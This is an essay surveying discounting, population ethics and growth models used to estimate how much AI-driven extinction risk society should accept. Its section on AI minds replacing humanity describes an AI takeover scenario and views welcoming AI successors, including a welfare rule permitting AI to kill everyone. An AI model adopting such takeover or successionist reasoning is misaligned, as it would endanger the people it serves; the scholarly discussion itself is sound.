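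We can't infer *k* from how much people leave to their children. Parents in Barro's model choose a bequest by comparing the utility they lose by consuming a little less with the utility their children gain. Adding 50 to every later generation's utility changes neither the loss nor the gain, so the bequest stays the same, but the acceptable risk changes. Even if we could estimate *β* perfectly from bequests, we still wouldn't know how much people mind extinction.

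Bequests are unreliable evidence of *β* too. Groth points out that people may leave money because they enjoy giving, because they like the power that comes with wealth, or because they die before spending their savings. He cites an estimate that only about half of net wealth accumulation in the United States represents intended transfers and bequests. Researchers can at least ask people directly about humanity's survival, through surveys and studies of altruistic willingness to pay.

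### People without children, and strangers

In Barro's model, people's concern for others extends only to their own descendants. Groth suggests imagining that each parent has at least one child, and the model treats each child as having a single parent. Someone who has no children and never will has no *β* term, so in the example they accept a risk of 20%, as a selfish person would.

This needn't change the figure for society, because in the model each child gets the same weight however many siblings it has. Suppose a quarter of every generation has no children and the rest have 4/3 each. The parents' weight on later generations rises from 4 to 5.3, but the average over everybody is still 4. *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting* (Eden 2024) makes the same assumption about siblings but calls it empirically controversial. If parents instead care about their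 children's average welfare regardless of how many they have, the weight of all later generations falls to 1.5 and the acceptable risk rises to about 9%.

Many childless people care about nieces, pupils or humanity in general, but the model leaves this out. Eden mentions a result by the economist Frikk Nesje that if people care about one another's children as well as their own, the social discount rate should be lower than the market interest rate.

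Strangers in the distant future get some weight, since they will be descended from somebody alive today. But after 100 generations, or about 3,000 years, each person's weight is 0.8¹⁰⁰, which is about two ten-billionths. If 8 billion people were alive then, all of them together would count for less than two people living now. Their weight in the model is this small because each parent in the line of descent cares somewhat less about their children than about themselves, not because those descendants might never exist.

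### Planners who also count later generations directly

A planner could give later generations their own weight in addition to the weight their ancestors give them. In Farhi and Werning's model in *Inequality and Social Discounting* (2007), if only the first generation's welfare counts, efficiency requires inequality to grow without bound and everyone's consumption to fall towards zero. Adding a positive but vanishing weight on each later generation makes the social discount factor (the weight on the next period relative to this one) higher than the private one, and nobody is trapped in misery.

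Suppose a planner gives generation *s* a direct weight of *α*ˢ on its all-in welfare. Generation *s* passes *β*ᵗ⁻ˢ of that on to generation *t*, so each generation from the living one up to *t* itself contributes something to *t*'s weight. The combined weight is the sum of *α*ˢ*β*ᵗ⁻ˢ over *s* from 0 to *t*:

*α*ᵗ + *α*ᵗ⁻¹*β* + … + *αβ*ᵗ⁻¹ + *β*ᵗ = (*α*ᵗ⁺¹ − *β*ᵗ⁺¹)/(*α* − *β*), if *α* and *β* differ.

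With *α* = 0.9 and *β* = 0.8, grandchildren count 0.81 + 0.72 + 0.64 = 2.17, more than twice as much as the living. The weight peaks at 2.69 for the fifth generation and doesn't drop below 1 until after the twentieth. In the example where AI leaves later people's welfare unchanged (and *k* is 0), the results are:

| Who counts later generations | Weight of the tenth | Weight of all later ones | Acceptable risk |
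| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Only the living, through altruism | 0.11 | 4 | 4.8% |
| Only the planner, directly | 0.35 | 9 | 2.4% |
| Both | 2.28 | 49 | 0.5% |

An obvious objection to the last row is that it counts descendants twice. A granddaughter's welfare enters once as her own and again as something her grandfather cares about. Eden attributes this objection to Ronald Dworkin, Paul Milgrom and Itai Sher, who argue that welfare analysis should ignore preferences about other people, especially when they express a moral concern. She reports Debraj Ray's reply that parents, as well as holding moral views about their descendants, take real pleasure in their happiness and suffer when they suffer, and that these feelings are part of the parents' own welfare like any other. The reply is convincing for a father watching his daughter grow up. It seems weaker for the tenth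 generation, whom he will never meet, although the thought of them may still matter to him. The objection doesn't apply to the second row, where later people get weight only through the concern of the living.

Eden thinks this dispute matters less than it appears to, because the planner in the last row leaves out the dead. Later generations get extra weight from their ancestors' love, but the living would too if their own parents and grandparents counted. If the planner extends the same weights backwards without end, generation *t*'s weight in the numerical case is 9 × 0.9ᵗ, which is exactly 0.9ᵗ relative to the living. The extra weight from altruism then cancels out, and the acceptable risk returns to the 2.4% in the third row.

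Whether to count the wishes of the dead is open to dispute. Eden argues that a planner who aggregates preferences must count them, because treating preferences about others differently from preferences about oneself would violate the Pareto condition. If welfare means experience, nothing that happens now can affect the welfare of the dead. Even then, she says, a planner who could make binding promises to people while they were alive would later act as if their wishes still counted.

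### Requiring every generation to agree

In *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, Feng and Ke (2018) ask which discount factors are compatible with agreement between people. Their planner uses the same factor in every period. If she must also follow any preference that everyone in the current generation shares, and people differ in patience, she has to adopt exactly one person's preferences. She can't average them, because the average doesn't have a constant factor. Two people with factors of 0.9 and 0.5 give the next period an average weight of 0.7 and the period after that 0.53, but a constant factor of 0.7 would give the later period 0.49.

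Feng and Ke propose instead that the planner must follow a shared preference only when everyone in every generation, present and future, holds it. By Harsanyi's reasoning, she must then maximise a weighted sum of all these people's utilities. They imagine a current generation so selfish that it would sacrifice the environment to consume more. A planner bound by the current generation's unanimous preferences would have to allow this, but under Feng and Ke's condition she can refuse. She could still give later people a weight of zero, so Feng and Ke also require her to give everyone in every generation some positive weight.

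These conditions set a minimum level of patience for the planner. Suppose every parent has *β* = 0.8 and the planner wants successive generations to have overall weights of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. Children already get 0.8 through their parents, so she adds 0.1 directly. If she wanted a social factor of 0.7 instead of 0.9, she would have to add −0.1, which would treat the children's own welfare as bad. The social factor therefore has to be above 0.8.

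When people differ in patience but value consumption in the same way, the planner need only be more patient than the least patient person. If their tastes also differ, as they almost always will, and the time horizon is long enough, she must be at least as patient in the long run as the most patient person. Feng and Ke's *Supplement to “Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto”* (2018) shows that the result still holds if children don't inherit their parents' patience.

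They take the theorem as support for near-zero discount rates like the one in Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change. But it requires such a rate only if somebody is already nearly that patient. If the most patient person has a discount factor of 0.8 per generation, the theorem allows a factor of 0.81 for society as well as 0.99, and in the example those give acceptable risks of 4.5% and 0.25%.

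### Later generations that are certain to exist

All of these models assume that there will be later generations. Births in Groth's version of Barro's model continue at a fixed rate, Galperti and Strulovici's generations go on forever, and each person in Farhi and Werning's model is followed by one descendant. Feng and Ke have the same number of people in every generation, and Eden compares consumption for a population that is given in advance. *Discounting, risk and inequality* (2014) says that work on discounting generally skips the difficult issues raised by uncertainty about the number of future generations. Each acceptable risk calculated above needed an extra assumption about what a generation that never exists contributes, and the table for different values of *k* shows how much the acceptable risk depends on that assumption.

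The chance that humanity dies out from other causes reduces the weight of later generations. If each generation has a 95% chance of being followed by another and *β* = 0.8, generation *t* gets weight (0.95 × 0.8)ᵗ. The total weight of later generations then falls from 4 to 3.2, and the acceptable risk rises from 4.8% to 5.7%.

Agreement across generations is much harder to extend, because people who are never born can't prefer one policy to another. A fifth generation that could object to Last Generation exists only under Continue. If the planner asks only people who exist under both policies, everyone she asks is alive now. Agreement across all generations then becomes agreement within the current one, which is the condition Feng and Ke wanted to replace.

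## Whether people who never exist are a loss: person-affecting and longtermist arguments

Leaving people who will never exist out of a decision is a mistake only if they have something to lose, and some philosophers think they don't. Narveson (1967) gave the classic argument in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*. He was answering the objection that utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, must think couples have a duty to have as many happy children as they can. He replied that the classical principle, that everyone should be as happy as possible, means that anyone who exists should be as happy as possible. It doesn't imply that there should be more people.

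Narveson imagines a king who tells the people of Fervia that their general happiness will rise because a city of extremely happy Martians is about to join the country. The average does go up, but no Fervian is any happier. Narveson thinks a happy child raises the average in the same misleading way. The parents may enjoy having the child, and that counts. But being born doesn't make the child happier, because there is no other state of the child to compare with. On his view, if nobody's happiness has increased, there is no moral reason to create the child.

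The philosopher J. J. C. Smart said he preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million equally happy beings. Narveson calls this a matter of taste. He points out that although we ought to keep our promises, it doesn't follow that we ought to make as many as possible.

Parfit writes in *On Doing the Best for Our Children* that Narveson wanted a "person-affecting" principle, which favors affecting people for the better, instead of an "impersonal" principle of increasing happiness. Thornley quotes Narveson's 1973 slogan in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality and says he shares it, though he argues against it.

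Under Last Generation, the earlier policy that ends all births, no living person is worse off, and the people it prevents don't exist to have a complaint. On Narveson's view, a sum of self-regarding preferences therefore correctly ranks it equal to Continue and leaves nothing out.

### Which people count

Extinction caused by AI would also kill 8 billion people, which is terrible on any of these views. They differ on who else counts. Thornley sorts them by which people they treat as "extra", meaning that those people's welfare doesn't matter in the same way as everyone else's:

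- On presentism, everyone who isn't alive yet is extra.
- On necessitarianism, people are extra if their existence depends on the choice.
- On actualism, people are extra if they never in fact exist.
- On comparativism, anyone who exists in only one of two outcomes is extra when we compare those two.

In Parfit's nuclear waste example, the victims of the leak would have been born whether or not the technician checked the tank. A presentist doesn't count them, because they weren't alive when he failed to check it. On the other three views, they count in full.

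To apply these views to AI, take the earlier invented example. Without AI, 8 billion living people and 100 billion people not yet born all have a welfare of 60. The living get 70 if AI goes well and 40 if it kills everyone. Assume for now that the same later people would be born with or without AI, as long as humanity survives. The acceptable risk is then:

| Whose welfare counts | AI leaves later people at 60 | AI raises later people to 75 |
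| --- | --- | --- |
| People alive now (presentism) | 33% | 33% |
| People who exist in every outcome (necessitarianism) | 33% | 33% |
| People who exist in both outcomes compared (comparativism) | 33% | 91% |
| People who actually exist (actualism), if humanity dies out | 33% | 33% |
| People who actually exist (actualism), if humanity survives | 1.3% | 20% |
| Everyone who might exist | 1.3% | 20% |

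The 91% arises because later people exist both without AI and if AI goes well, so a comparativist counts their gain of 15 each. If AI causes extinction, they never exist, so the comparativist ignores what they would lose. A society that reasoned this way would take enormous risks to benefit people who might never be born because of those risks.

Actualism has a different oddity, which is that a society can't know whether a risk is acceptable until it has taken it. Suppose a society in the middle column accepts a 10% risk. If everyone dies, the later people never become actual, so the decision was acceptable. If humanity survives, the later people are actual, so the decision was reckless.

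Thornley says that how to extend person-affecting views to risk is still an open question, and the table's figures depend on one answer to it. Suppose someone is certain to be born if there is no AI and has a 95% chance of being born if there is. In the table, this person's existence counts as dependent on the choice. A necessitarian could instead say that the person will almost certainly exist either way and should count, which would bring the acceptable risk close to the figures in the last row.

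### Different people in every future

AI would change almost completely who is born, so Parfit's non-identity problem fully applies to person-affecting views. In Thornley's version, we can create either Healthy, with a welfare of 100, or Unhealthy, with a welfare of 1. Unhealthy's life would be just worth living, and Unhealthy could not have had a better one, so Unhealthy would have no complaint.

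On a narrow person-affecting view, Healthy and Unhealthy are different people, so both are extra and we may create either. Many people find this hard to believe. On a wide view, we treat them as if they were one person who could have a welfare of either 100 or 1, so we must create Healthy.

The comparativist's 91% depends on whether we take a narrow or a wide view. On a narrow view, the people who would live after AI went well are not the people who would have lived without it, so nobody gains the extra 15 and the acceptable risk returns to 33%. On a wide view, we can pair the two groups, and the figure stays at 91%. Pairing still gives no weight to the people whom extinction would prevent from existing, and here it raises the risk the comparativist will accept.

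Pairing people up also weakens the original argument. Thornley notes that wide views are hard to reconcile with the principle that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for some person, since creating Healthy is better for nobody. If an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone, the fact that the never-born have no complaint doesn't show that preventing them is no loss. Defenders of a wide view can reply that Healthy and Unhealthy give us two lives to compare, whereas extinction gives us none to compare with the lives it prevents. This reply is consistent, but it amounts to saying that the number of lives doesn't matter, which is the point in dispute.

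In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley argues that every version of the person-affecting view faces problems. Narrow views must accept at least one of three implausible verdicts in an expanded form of the non-identity case, and wide views have trouble with a two-stage form. He thinks one plausible implication is that governments should do more to reduce the risk of extinction this century.

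### Miserable lives and happy lives

Narveson also held that a couple who know their child would be miserable have a duty not to have it. This looks inconsistent, because if being born can't make a happy child better off, it presumably can't make a miserable child worse off either. Some person-affecting views accept this symmetry. Thornley objects with the case of Nikita, who makes existing people slightly worse off to prevent a huge number of awful lives. If the welfare of extra people never matters, Nikita acts wrongly, which hardly anyone would believe.

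Many defenders therefore say that misery counts against creating someone but happiness doesn't count in favour, a position known as the procreation asymmetry. Narveson argued that parents who have a miserable child have broken a duty not to inflict misery, because they have inflicted it on someone who now exists. In his view, a couple who have no child can't have broken a duty to make everyone as happy as possible, because there is no child who is less happy than he or she could have been.

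That explains why the couple have done nothing wrong. But someone could accept the explanation and still share Smart's preference for the larger universe, and Narveson's only answer is to call this preference a matter of taste. Frick's doctoral thesis, *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014), defends the asymmetry. Pummer, in *Adding Happy People*, thinks none of the attempts to defend it succeeds. He concludes that we have about as much reason to bring about trillions of happy lives on other planets as to prevent trillions of miserable ones.

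The asymmetry might also seem to make extinction desirable. Among billions of later people, some will be miserable. If their misery counts against creating them and everyone else's happiness counts for nothing, it would be better to stop having children altogether. Mogensen, who finds this argument in work by the philosopher Nils Holtug, thinks it fails, because something neutral doesn't behave like a zero in a sum:

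| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann alone | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| Two modest lives added | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One bad life and one good life added | 5 | −1 | 5 |

By neutrality, adding two modest lives is no worse than Ann existing alone. The bottom row is better than the middle one, since Cara gains 4 and Ben loses only 2. So the bottom row can't be worse than Ann existing alone, even though it contains a life that isn't worth living. Cara's good life offsets Ben's bad one, although adding a good life was supposed to make no difference. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy".

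Neutrality also cancels benefits. Suppose Ann's welfare rises from 5 to 6 and Ben comes into existence at 1. It would be better if both lived at 5. By neutrality, Ann and Ben both living at 5 is no better than Ann living alone at 5. So the outcome in which Ann gains is also no better than Ann living alone at 5.

Someone who accepts the asymmetry thus needn't welcome extinction, but will find it hard to call extinction worse than survival. They might, for instance, value survival for the sake of art or science but find that all the neutral lives that come with it cancel that value. Steele (2022) points out that neutrality also doesn't keep future people out of decisions about the present, since it is consistent with saying that enough expected good lives in the future can offset an extreme decline in present lives.

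### The longtermist calculation

On an impersonal view, good lives that never happen are a loss, and longtermists estimate its size by multiplying three numbers:

value of a reduction in risk = expected number of future lives × average welfare × reduction in the probability of extinction.

(Someone with a critical level above zero would first subtract it from average welfare.)

As an example, Thornley compares two donations of $4,500. One goes to the Against Malaria Foundation and saves one child, who lives for another 70 years. The other goes to the Nuclear Threat Initiative and lowers the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹⁶. If humanity survives, 10¹⁷ more people will each live for 70 years. Multiplying 10¹⁷ by 10⁻¹⁶ gives 10 expected lives, or 700 years of life, compared with the child's 70.

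Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) makes the best-known case of this kind. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, 10²³ people could be alive at once, and every second of delay in settling these stars would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

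Bostrom concludes from this argument that reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential) matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the usable future is a billion years long, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of it, and a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of extinction loses the same amount on average. He therefore claims that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

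The same reasoning gives an acceptable risk for AI. If going ahead now, instead of waiting for safer methods, brings this billion-year future forward by a century, it gains one ten-millionth of the total. The highest extra risk worth taking is therefore one in ten million.

Bostrom reaches a different answer for a person-affecting utilitarian. Sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the roughly 6 billion people then alive, so preventing it is very important but does not override every other concern. If technology might let some living people survive to enjoy a vastly better future, how soon it arrives also matters to them. They have to weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the technology arrives. Bostrom modelled this trade-off in 2026.

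Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, argue that what matters most about our choices now is how they affect the far future. They give these numbers of future lives, taken from work by the researcher Toby Newberry:

| Where civilisation lives | Without digital minds | With digital minds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earth only | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |

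The largest scenarios dominate any average. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives, whatever the chances of the other scenarios. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimates about 10³⁰ expected lives overall. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate and repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ for readers who don't want tiny chances of galactic settlement to determine the result.

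Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. Each $100 then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 10⁻¹², which saves the equivalent of a trillion lives on their main estimate of the future population and 100 on their lowest. Spending $100 on malaria nets saves 0.025 lives. They admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports their AI figures. If the risk and the share removed were both 0.001%, $100 would save only 0.001 lives on the lowest population estimate, fewer than the nets would. They consider that combination unreasonable.

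In the earlier example, counting even 10¹⁴ later lives would lower the acceptable risk from 1.3% to 0.0013% if later people have 60 with or without AI.

### If the danger doesn't end

All these totals depend on humanity lasting a very long time if it survives AI. The philosopher David Thorstad questions this assumption in *High risk, low reward*, using a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value *v* and carries the same risk of extinction *r*. If humanity gets through the present century, the expected value of that century and all later ones is *v*/*r*. That equals the value of 5 centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and of 1,000 centuries if it is 0.1%.

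Making the present century completely safe raises the chance of getting through it by *r*, so it is worth

*r* × *v*/*r* = *v*.

Eliminating extinction risk for one century is worth one century of human life, however high the risk is, because the risk cancels out of the calculation. If the risk is 20% a century, lowering it by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 5 centuries, or five years of human life at its present scale. Bostrom valued a reduction of one percentage point at over 10 million years.

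Thorstad also tries models in which later centuries are worth more. If a century's value grows with the square of time, reducing this century's extinction risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 present centuries when the risk is 20% per century, and about 5 million when it is 0.02%. People who think the risk is high in every century therefore have much less reason to think that reducing it now is astronomically valuable.

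Reducing extinction risk becomes hugely valuable again if the present is a "time of perils", after which the risk drops and stays low. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds 100 centuries to humanity's expected future. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the same cut adds about 13, because humanity will probably die out before the safe period begins. Thorstad thinks the evidence for such a drop is weak.

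Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, finds related problems in published estimates. Bostrom claimed in a later paper that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives, assuming humanity could live on Earth for another billion years. But for humanity to have even a millionth of a percentage point chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century has to be below about two in a million. Thorstad also reworks a study of spending on protection against biological disasters. One of its estimates, $18 to $50 for each year of life saved, rises to between $7,100 and $20,000 if the risk of extinction from all causes is 20% per century, because people saved from one disaster may soon die in another. He adds that standard population models give a significant chance that the future population will be well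 under a billion.

These corrections reduce the longtermist figures enormously, but the acceptable risk remains well below what self-regarding people would choose. With 10 billion people per century and a 20% extinction risk in each century, the expected number of later people is 40 billion. In the earlier example, this gives an acceptable risk of 3%, one-eleventh of the 33% from counting only the living.

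Continuing danger from other sources can also be a reason to build AI now. Suppose AI, if it goes well, would protect humanity from nearly every other threat. Waiting a century to build it more safely would then expose humanity to another century at a 20% risk of extinction, so a longtermist should accept an extinction risk of up to 20% from building it now. This argument depends on AI ending the time of perils, and nobody knows whether it would.

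### If future lives are bad, or count for less

The second number in the longtermist calculation, average welfare, could be negative, and Mogensen collects reasons for thinking so. David Benatar holds that it would be better if there were no more conscious life, partly because he thinks the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it, while the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to benefit. Todd May argues that human extinction may be desirable because of what people do to animals. Our treatment of animals also suggests that we might mistreat digital minds we regard as tools. Near the end of his life, Parfit leaned towards thinking that humanity's future would be worth it, but he wrote only that our descendants "might" make it very good.

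If average future welfare is below zero, a larger future population makes the future worse, so high population estimates count in favour of extinction. Mogensen thinks extinction would be very bad despite these arguments, according to Qureshi and Wiblin's notes on an interview with him for the *80,000 Hours* podcast. Greaves and MacAskill observe that work on AI could be worthwhile even for a pessimist, because it can improve a long future that will happen anyway.

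They are less flexible about discounting. A zero rate of pure time preference, meaning welfare doesn't count for less just because it comes later, is "near-essential" to their argument. At a rate of 1% a year, all future welfare adds up to only about 100 years' worth at today's level, however long humanity lasts. A one-year delay then loses about 1% of the total, so reducing extinction risk by one percentage point justifies about one year of delay. Bostrom says his conclusion holds with some discounting, but the rate would have to be far below 1%.

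According to Greaves and MacAskill, almost all moral philosophers reject such discounting. Economists are more divided. In a survey of experts on the subject, 38% favoured a zero rate. Thorstad's argument doesn't depend on this dispute, because later centuries count for less in his model only because humanity may not reach them.

### If AI minds take humanity's place

An AI that killed everyone, unlike an asteroid, might go on to build a civilisation. Greaves and MacAskill note that in the standard story of an AI takeover, the system settles other star systems in pursuit of its goals, and a large workforce would help it do so. Nearly all of those workers might be AIs. If they have moral status, meaning that their interests matter in their own right, the number of future lives doesn't fall to zero, and a takeover mostly changes how good those lives are.

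For this reason, Greaves and MacAskill think the case for preventing an AI catastrophe relies less on controversial views about population than the case for preventing other extinctions. On a wide person-affecting view, we can pair AI minds with the people who would otherwise have lived and ask which group fares better, but a narrow view rules out this comparison. Presentists count neither group, so they should still accept a 33% risk in the example.

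On an impersonal view, the loss is the difference between the two futures. Suppose that after human extinction there are 100 billion AI lives in place of the 100 billion later human ones, each of which would have had a welfare of 60:

| What the AI lives are like | Acceptable risk |
| --- | --- |
| Not conscious, with no welfare | 1.3% |
| Conscious, with a welfare of 30 | 2.5% |
| Conscious, with a welfare of 60 | 33% |
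| Conscious and miserable, at −60 | 0.7% |

Under a rule that only adds up welfare, society should go ahead at a welfare of 61.6 or more, even if AI is certain to kill everyone. Many people would call this monstrous, since it means knowingly killing 8 billion people to make room for others, but nothing in the rule forbids it.

Longtermists can't easily ignore this possibility. Most of the lives in Newberry's estimate are digital, so anyone who uses it already counts digital minds when humanity survives. To treat the minds left after a takeover differently, they would need a reason to think those minds would be fewer, worse off or not conscious. One possible reason is that people would have designed the original system as a tool, without considering whether its existence would be good for it.

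Some people would welcome AI successors. In The Trajectory's interview *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, the cosmologist Martin Rees describes humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and minds that design their own successors. The programme's host, Dan Faggella, organised a symposium in New York in September 2025 on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson, according to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a newsletter version of a Vox article. The full article, *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026), sides with Carson and calls for a new humanism to stop the "AI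 successionists".

Intermediate views accept some successors to humanity and reject others. *Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, says that the permanent loss of consciousness might be a total loss, and that AI successors would be more acceptable if they were clearly separate individuals. Mogensen describes two other views. People who want to conserve humanity as something valuable that already exists would probably reject radically alien descendants. People who care mainly about which values govern the future could accept very alien minds, provided that they had developed from us by changes we could endorse.

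Nobody can yet say with confidence whether a future AI would be conscious. If a society thought its AI successors were equally likely to have lives as good as ours or no experiences at all, the acceptable risk in the example would be 2.5%, not much above the 1.3% for an empty world. Even if it were 90% confident that they would have lives as good as ours, the acceptable risk would be only 9.5%.

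## Growth models that compute an acceptable extinction risk

The acceptable risks so far have come from invented welfare figures. Jones instead builds an economic model in which welfare depends on how much people consume and how long they live, and fits it to the value that Americans place on a year of life. An economics journal published a version of this work as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), but the equations and figures below come from his 2023 working paper unless another source is named.

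### Why the number of people cancels out

In the simpler of Jones's two models, society chooses how many years to run an advanced AI before switching it off for good. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10% and brings a 1% chance of extinction. Jones says he made up the 1% and chose 10% growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt. The model treats all the growth and risk as arriving immediately, and if humanity survives, consumption stays the same forever after.

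Write *u*(*c*) for a person's welfare in a year with consumption *c*, *N* for the number of people and *ρ* for the discount rate. An endless future is then worth *u*(*c*) × *N*/*ρ*. If *g* is yearly growth and *h* is the yearly risk of extinction, running the AI for one more year has two effects:

- an expected loss from extinction of *h* × *u*(*c*) × *N*/*ρ*
- a gain from growth of *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) × *N*/*ρ*, where *u*′(*c*) is the welfare from one more unit of consumption.

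*N*/*ρ* appears in both, so it cancels. The planner should switch the AI off once

*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/*h*.

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at 6 in the United States today. A typical official figure of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left comes to $250,000 a year, while average consumption is about $40,000. With *g*/*h* = 10, the AI should run until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption.

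How long the planner runs the AI depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, until consumption has grown 55-fold, at a total extinction risk of 33%. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so the planner stops after 4.5 years at a total risk of 4%. At 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years at a risk of 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner doesn't switch the AI on in any of these cases.

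Leaving out people not yet born would not change any of these numbers. Everyone who ever lives gets the same gain from AI and stands to lose the same welfare, so a planner would make the same choice whether counting a thousand generations or only the living.

### Growth without AI, pauses and extra people

This result depends on there being no growth without AI. Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), a post extending the model for an effective altruist audience, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year whenever the AI is off and spreads the risk over time. His planner counts later people as well as those alive now, in a population of constant size, but gives later dates less weight. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15 at one of the discount rates he tries, which cuts the total risk from about 31% to 14%. At another setting,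 the planner no longer uses AI at all.

Houlden also looks at a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, when AI would bring 30% growth. The pause raises welfare only if risk aversion is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. Otherwise, the delay reduces welfare by more than the added safety raises it. In the best case, welfare rises by 3.27%. He then lets the planner choose the length of the pause. If risk aversion is low, a lower discount rate makes the best pause much longer. Those results need some caution because Houlden reported in August 2025 that his code had missed the true optimum in some cases. With the corrected code, pausing is optimal at some settings.

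His most surprising result comes from letting AI increase the population, for example through medicine, space settlement or digital minds. If the population grows at a rate *n* while the AI runs, the planner acts as if the yearly risk were *h* − *n*. With logarithmic utility and a yearly risk of 2%, Jones's planner leaves the AI off. If AI also makes the population grow by 1% a year, the planner should run it for 40 years, at a total extinction risk of 55%.

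A planner like this would accept a coin toss that would either cause extinction or slightly more than double total welfare, and would accept it every time someone offered it. After ten tosses, humanity's chance of survival would be about one in a thousand. So counting everyone who might live doesn't guarantee caution about extinction.

### How births enter the discount rate

Jones's richer model also includes 2% growth without AI. Society either adopts AI permanently or never does, and the whole extinction risk arrives at the moment of adoption. The planner adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date. Births increase the population at a rate *b* and deaths reduce it at a rate *m*, so the effective discount rate is

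*r* = *ρ* − *b* + *m*.

A higher birth rate lowers *r* and gives the future more weight, while *ρ* shrinks everyone's later welfare, including that of people alive today.

Jones sets *ρ* − *b* and *m* at 1% each, which makes *r* 2%. At a risk aversion of 2, with today's consumption counted as 1, a value of life of 6 means that a year's welfare is 7 − 1/*c*. That is 6 today and can never go above 7. Total welfare per person now alive is then

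7/*r* − 1/(*r* + *g*).

This comes to 325 without AI, about 341.7 with 10% growth, and 350 if consumption becomes infinite at once, which Jones calls a singularity. The acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9% for 10% growth and 1 − 325/350 = 7.1% for the singularity. His full results, with mortality unchanged, are:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
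| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, infinite wealth justifies only slightly more extinction risk than 10% growth does, because people are already close to the highest welfare that consumption can give them. In Stanford GSB Insights (2024), Jones says that 10% growth would be "just as good as a singularity" and that none of his results are predictions or recommendations.

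### Leaving the births out

For infinite consumption with mortality unchanged, Jones derives a short formula. With *γ* for risk aversion, *v* for the value of a year of life and *g*₀ for growth without AI, the acceptable risk is

*δ*\* = 1/(1 + (*γ* − 1)*v*) × 1/(1 + (*γ* − 1)*g*₀/*r*).

At *γ* = 2, *v* = 6 and *g*₀ = 2%, this is 1/7 × *r*/(*r* + 0.02). An effective rate *r* of 2% gives the 7.1% in the table.

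The formula also gives the acceptable risk when the planner counts only people alive now. Jones doesn't give separate values for *ρ* and *b*, so suppose that births are 1% of the population a year, which keeps its size constant. That makes *ρ* 2%. If the planner leaves out people not yet born, the group that counts shrinks by 1% a year as its members die. The effective rate then rises to 3%, and the acceptable risk rises by only 1.4 percentage points, to 8.6%.

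Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, support this way of removing births. In their model, people discount the future only because they might die or humanity might go extinct. A selfish person's discount rate is *m* + *M*, where *M* is the yearly risk of human extinction. For a family line or for society as a whole, the long-run rate is *m* + *M* − *b*, because births replace the people who die. If the population is constant, society's rate is *M*.

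Put *M* in the place of *ρ* and the calculation works for any discount rate:

| *ρ* | Acceptable risk, counting everyone | Counting only the living |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 7.1% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 7.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 5.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 4.8% |

Leaving out births makes little difference at ordinary discount rates. At a rate of 2%, for example, people not yet born have only a third of the total weight. At 0.1%, living people would accept about seven times as much risk as a planner who counts everyone, and at 0.01% nearly seventy times as much. The risk living people would accept hardly falls below 4.8%, even at very low discount rates, because they can lose only the rest of their own lives.

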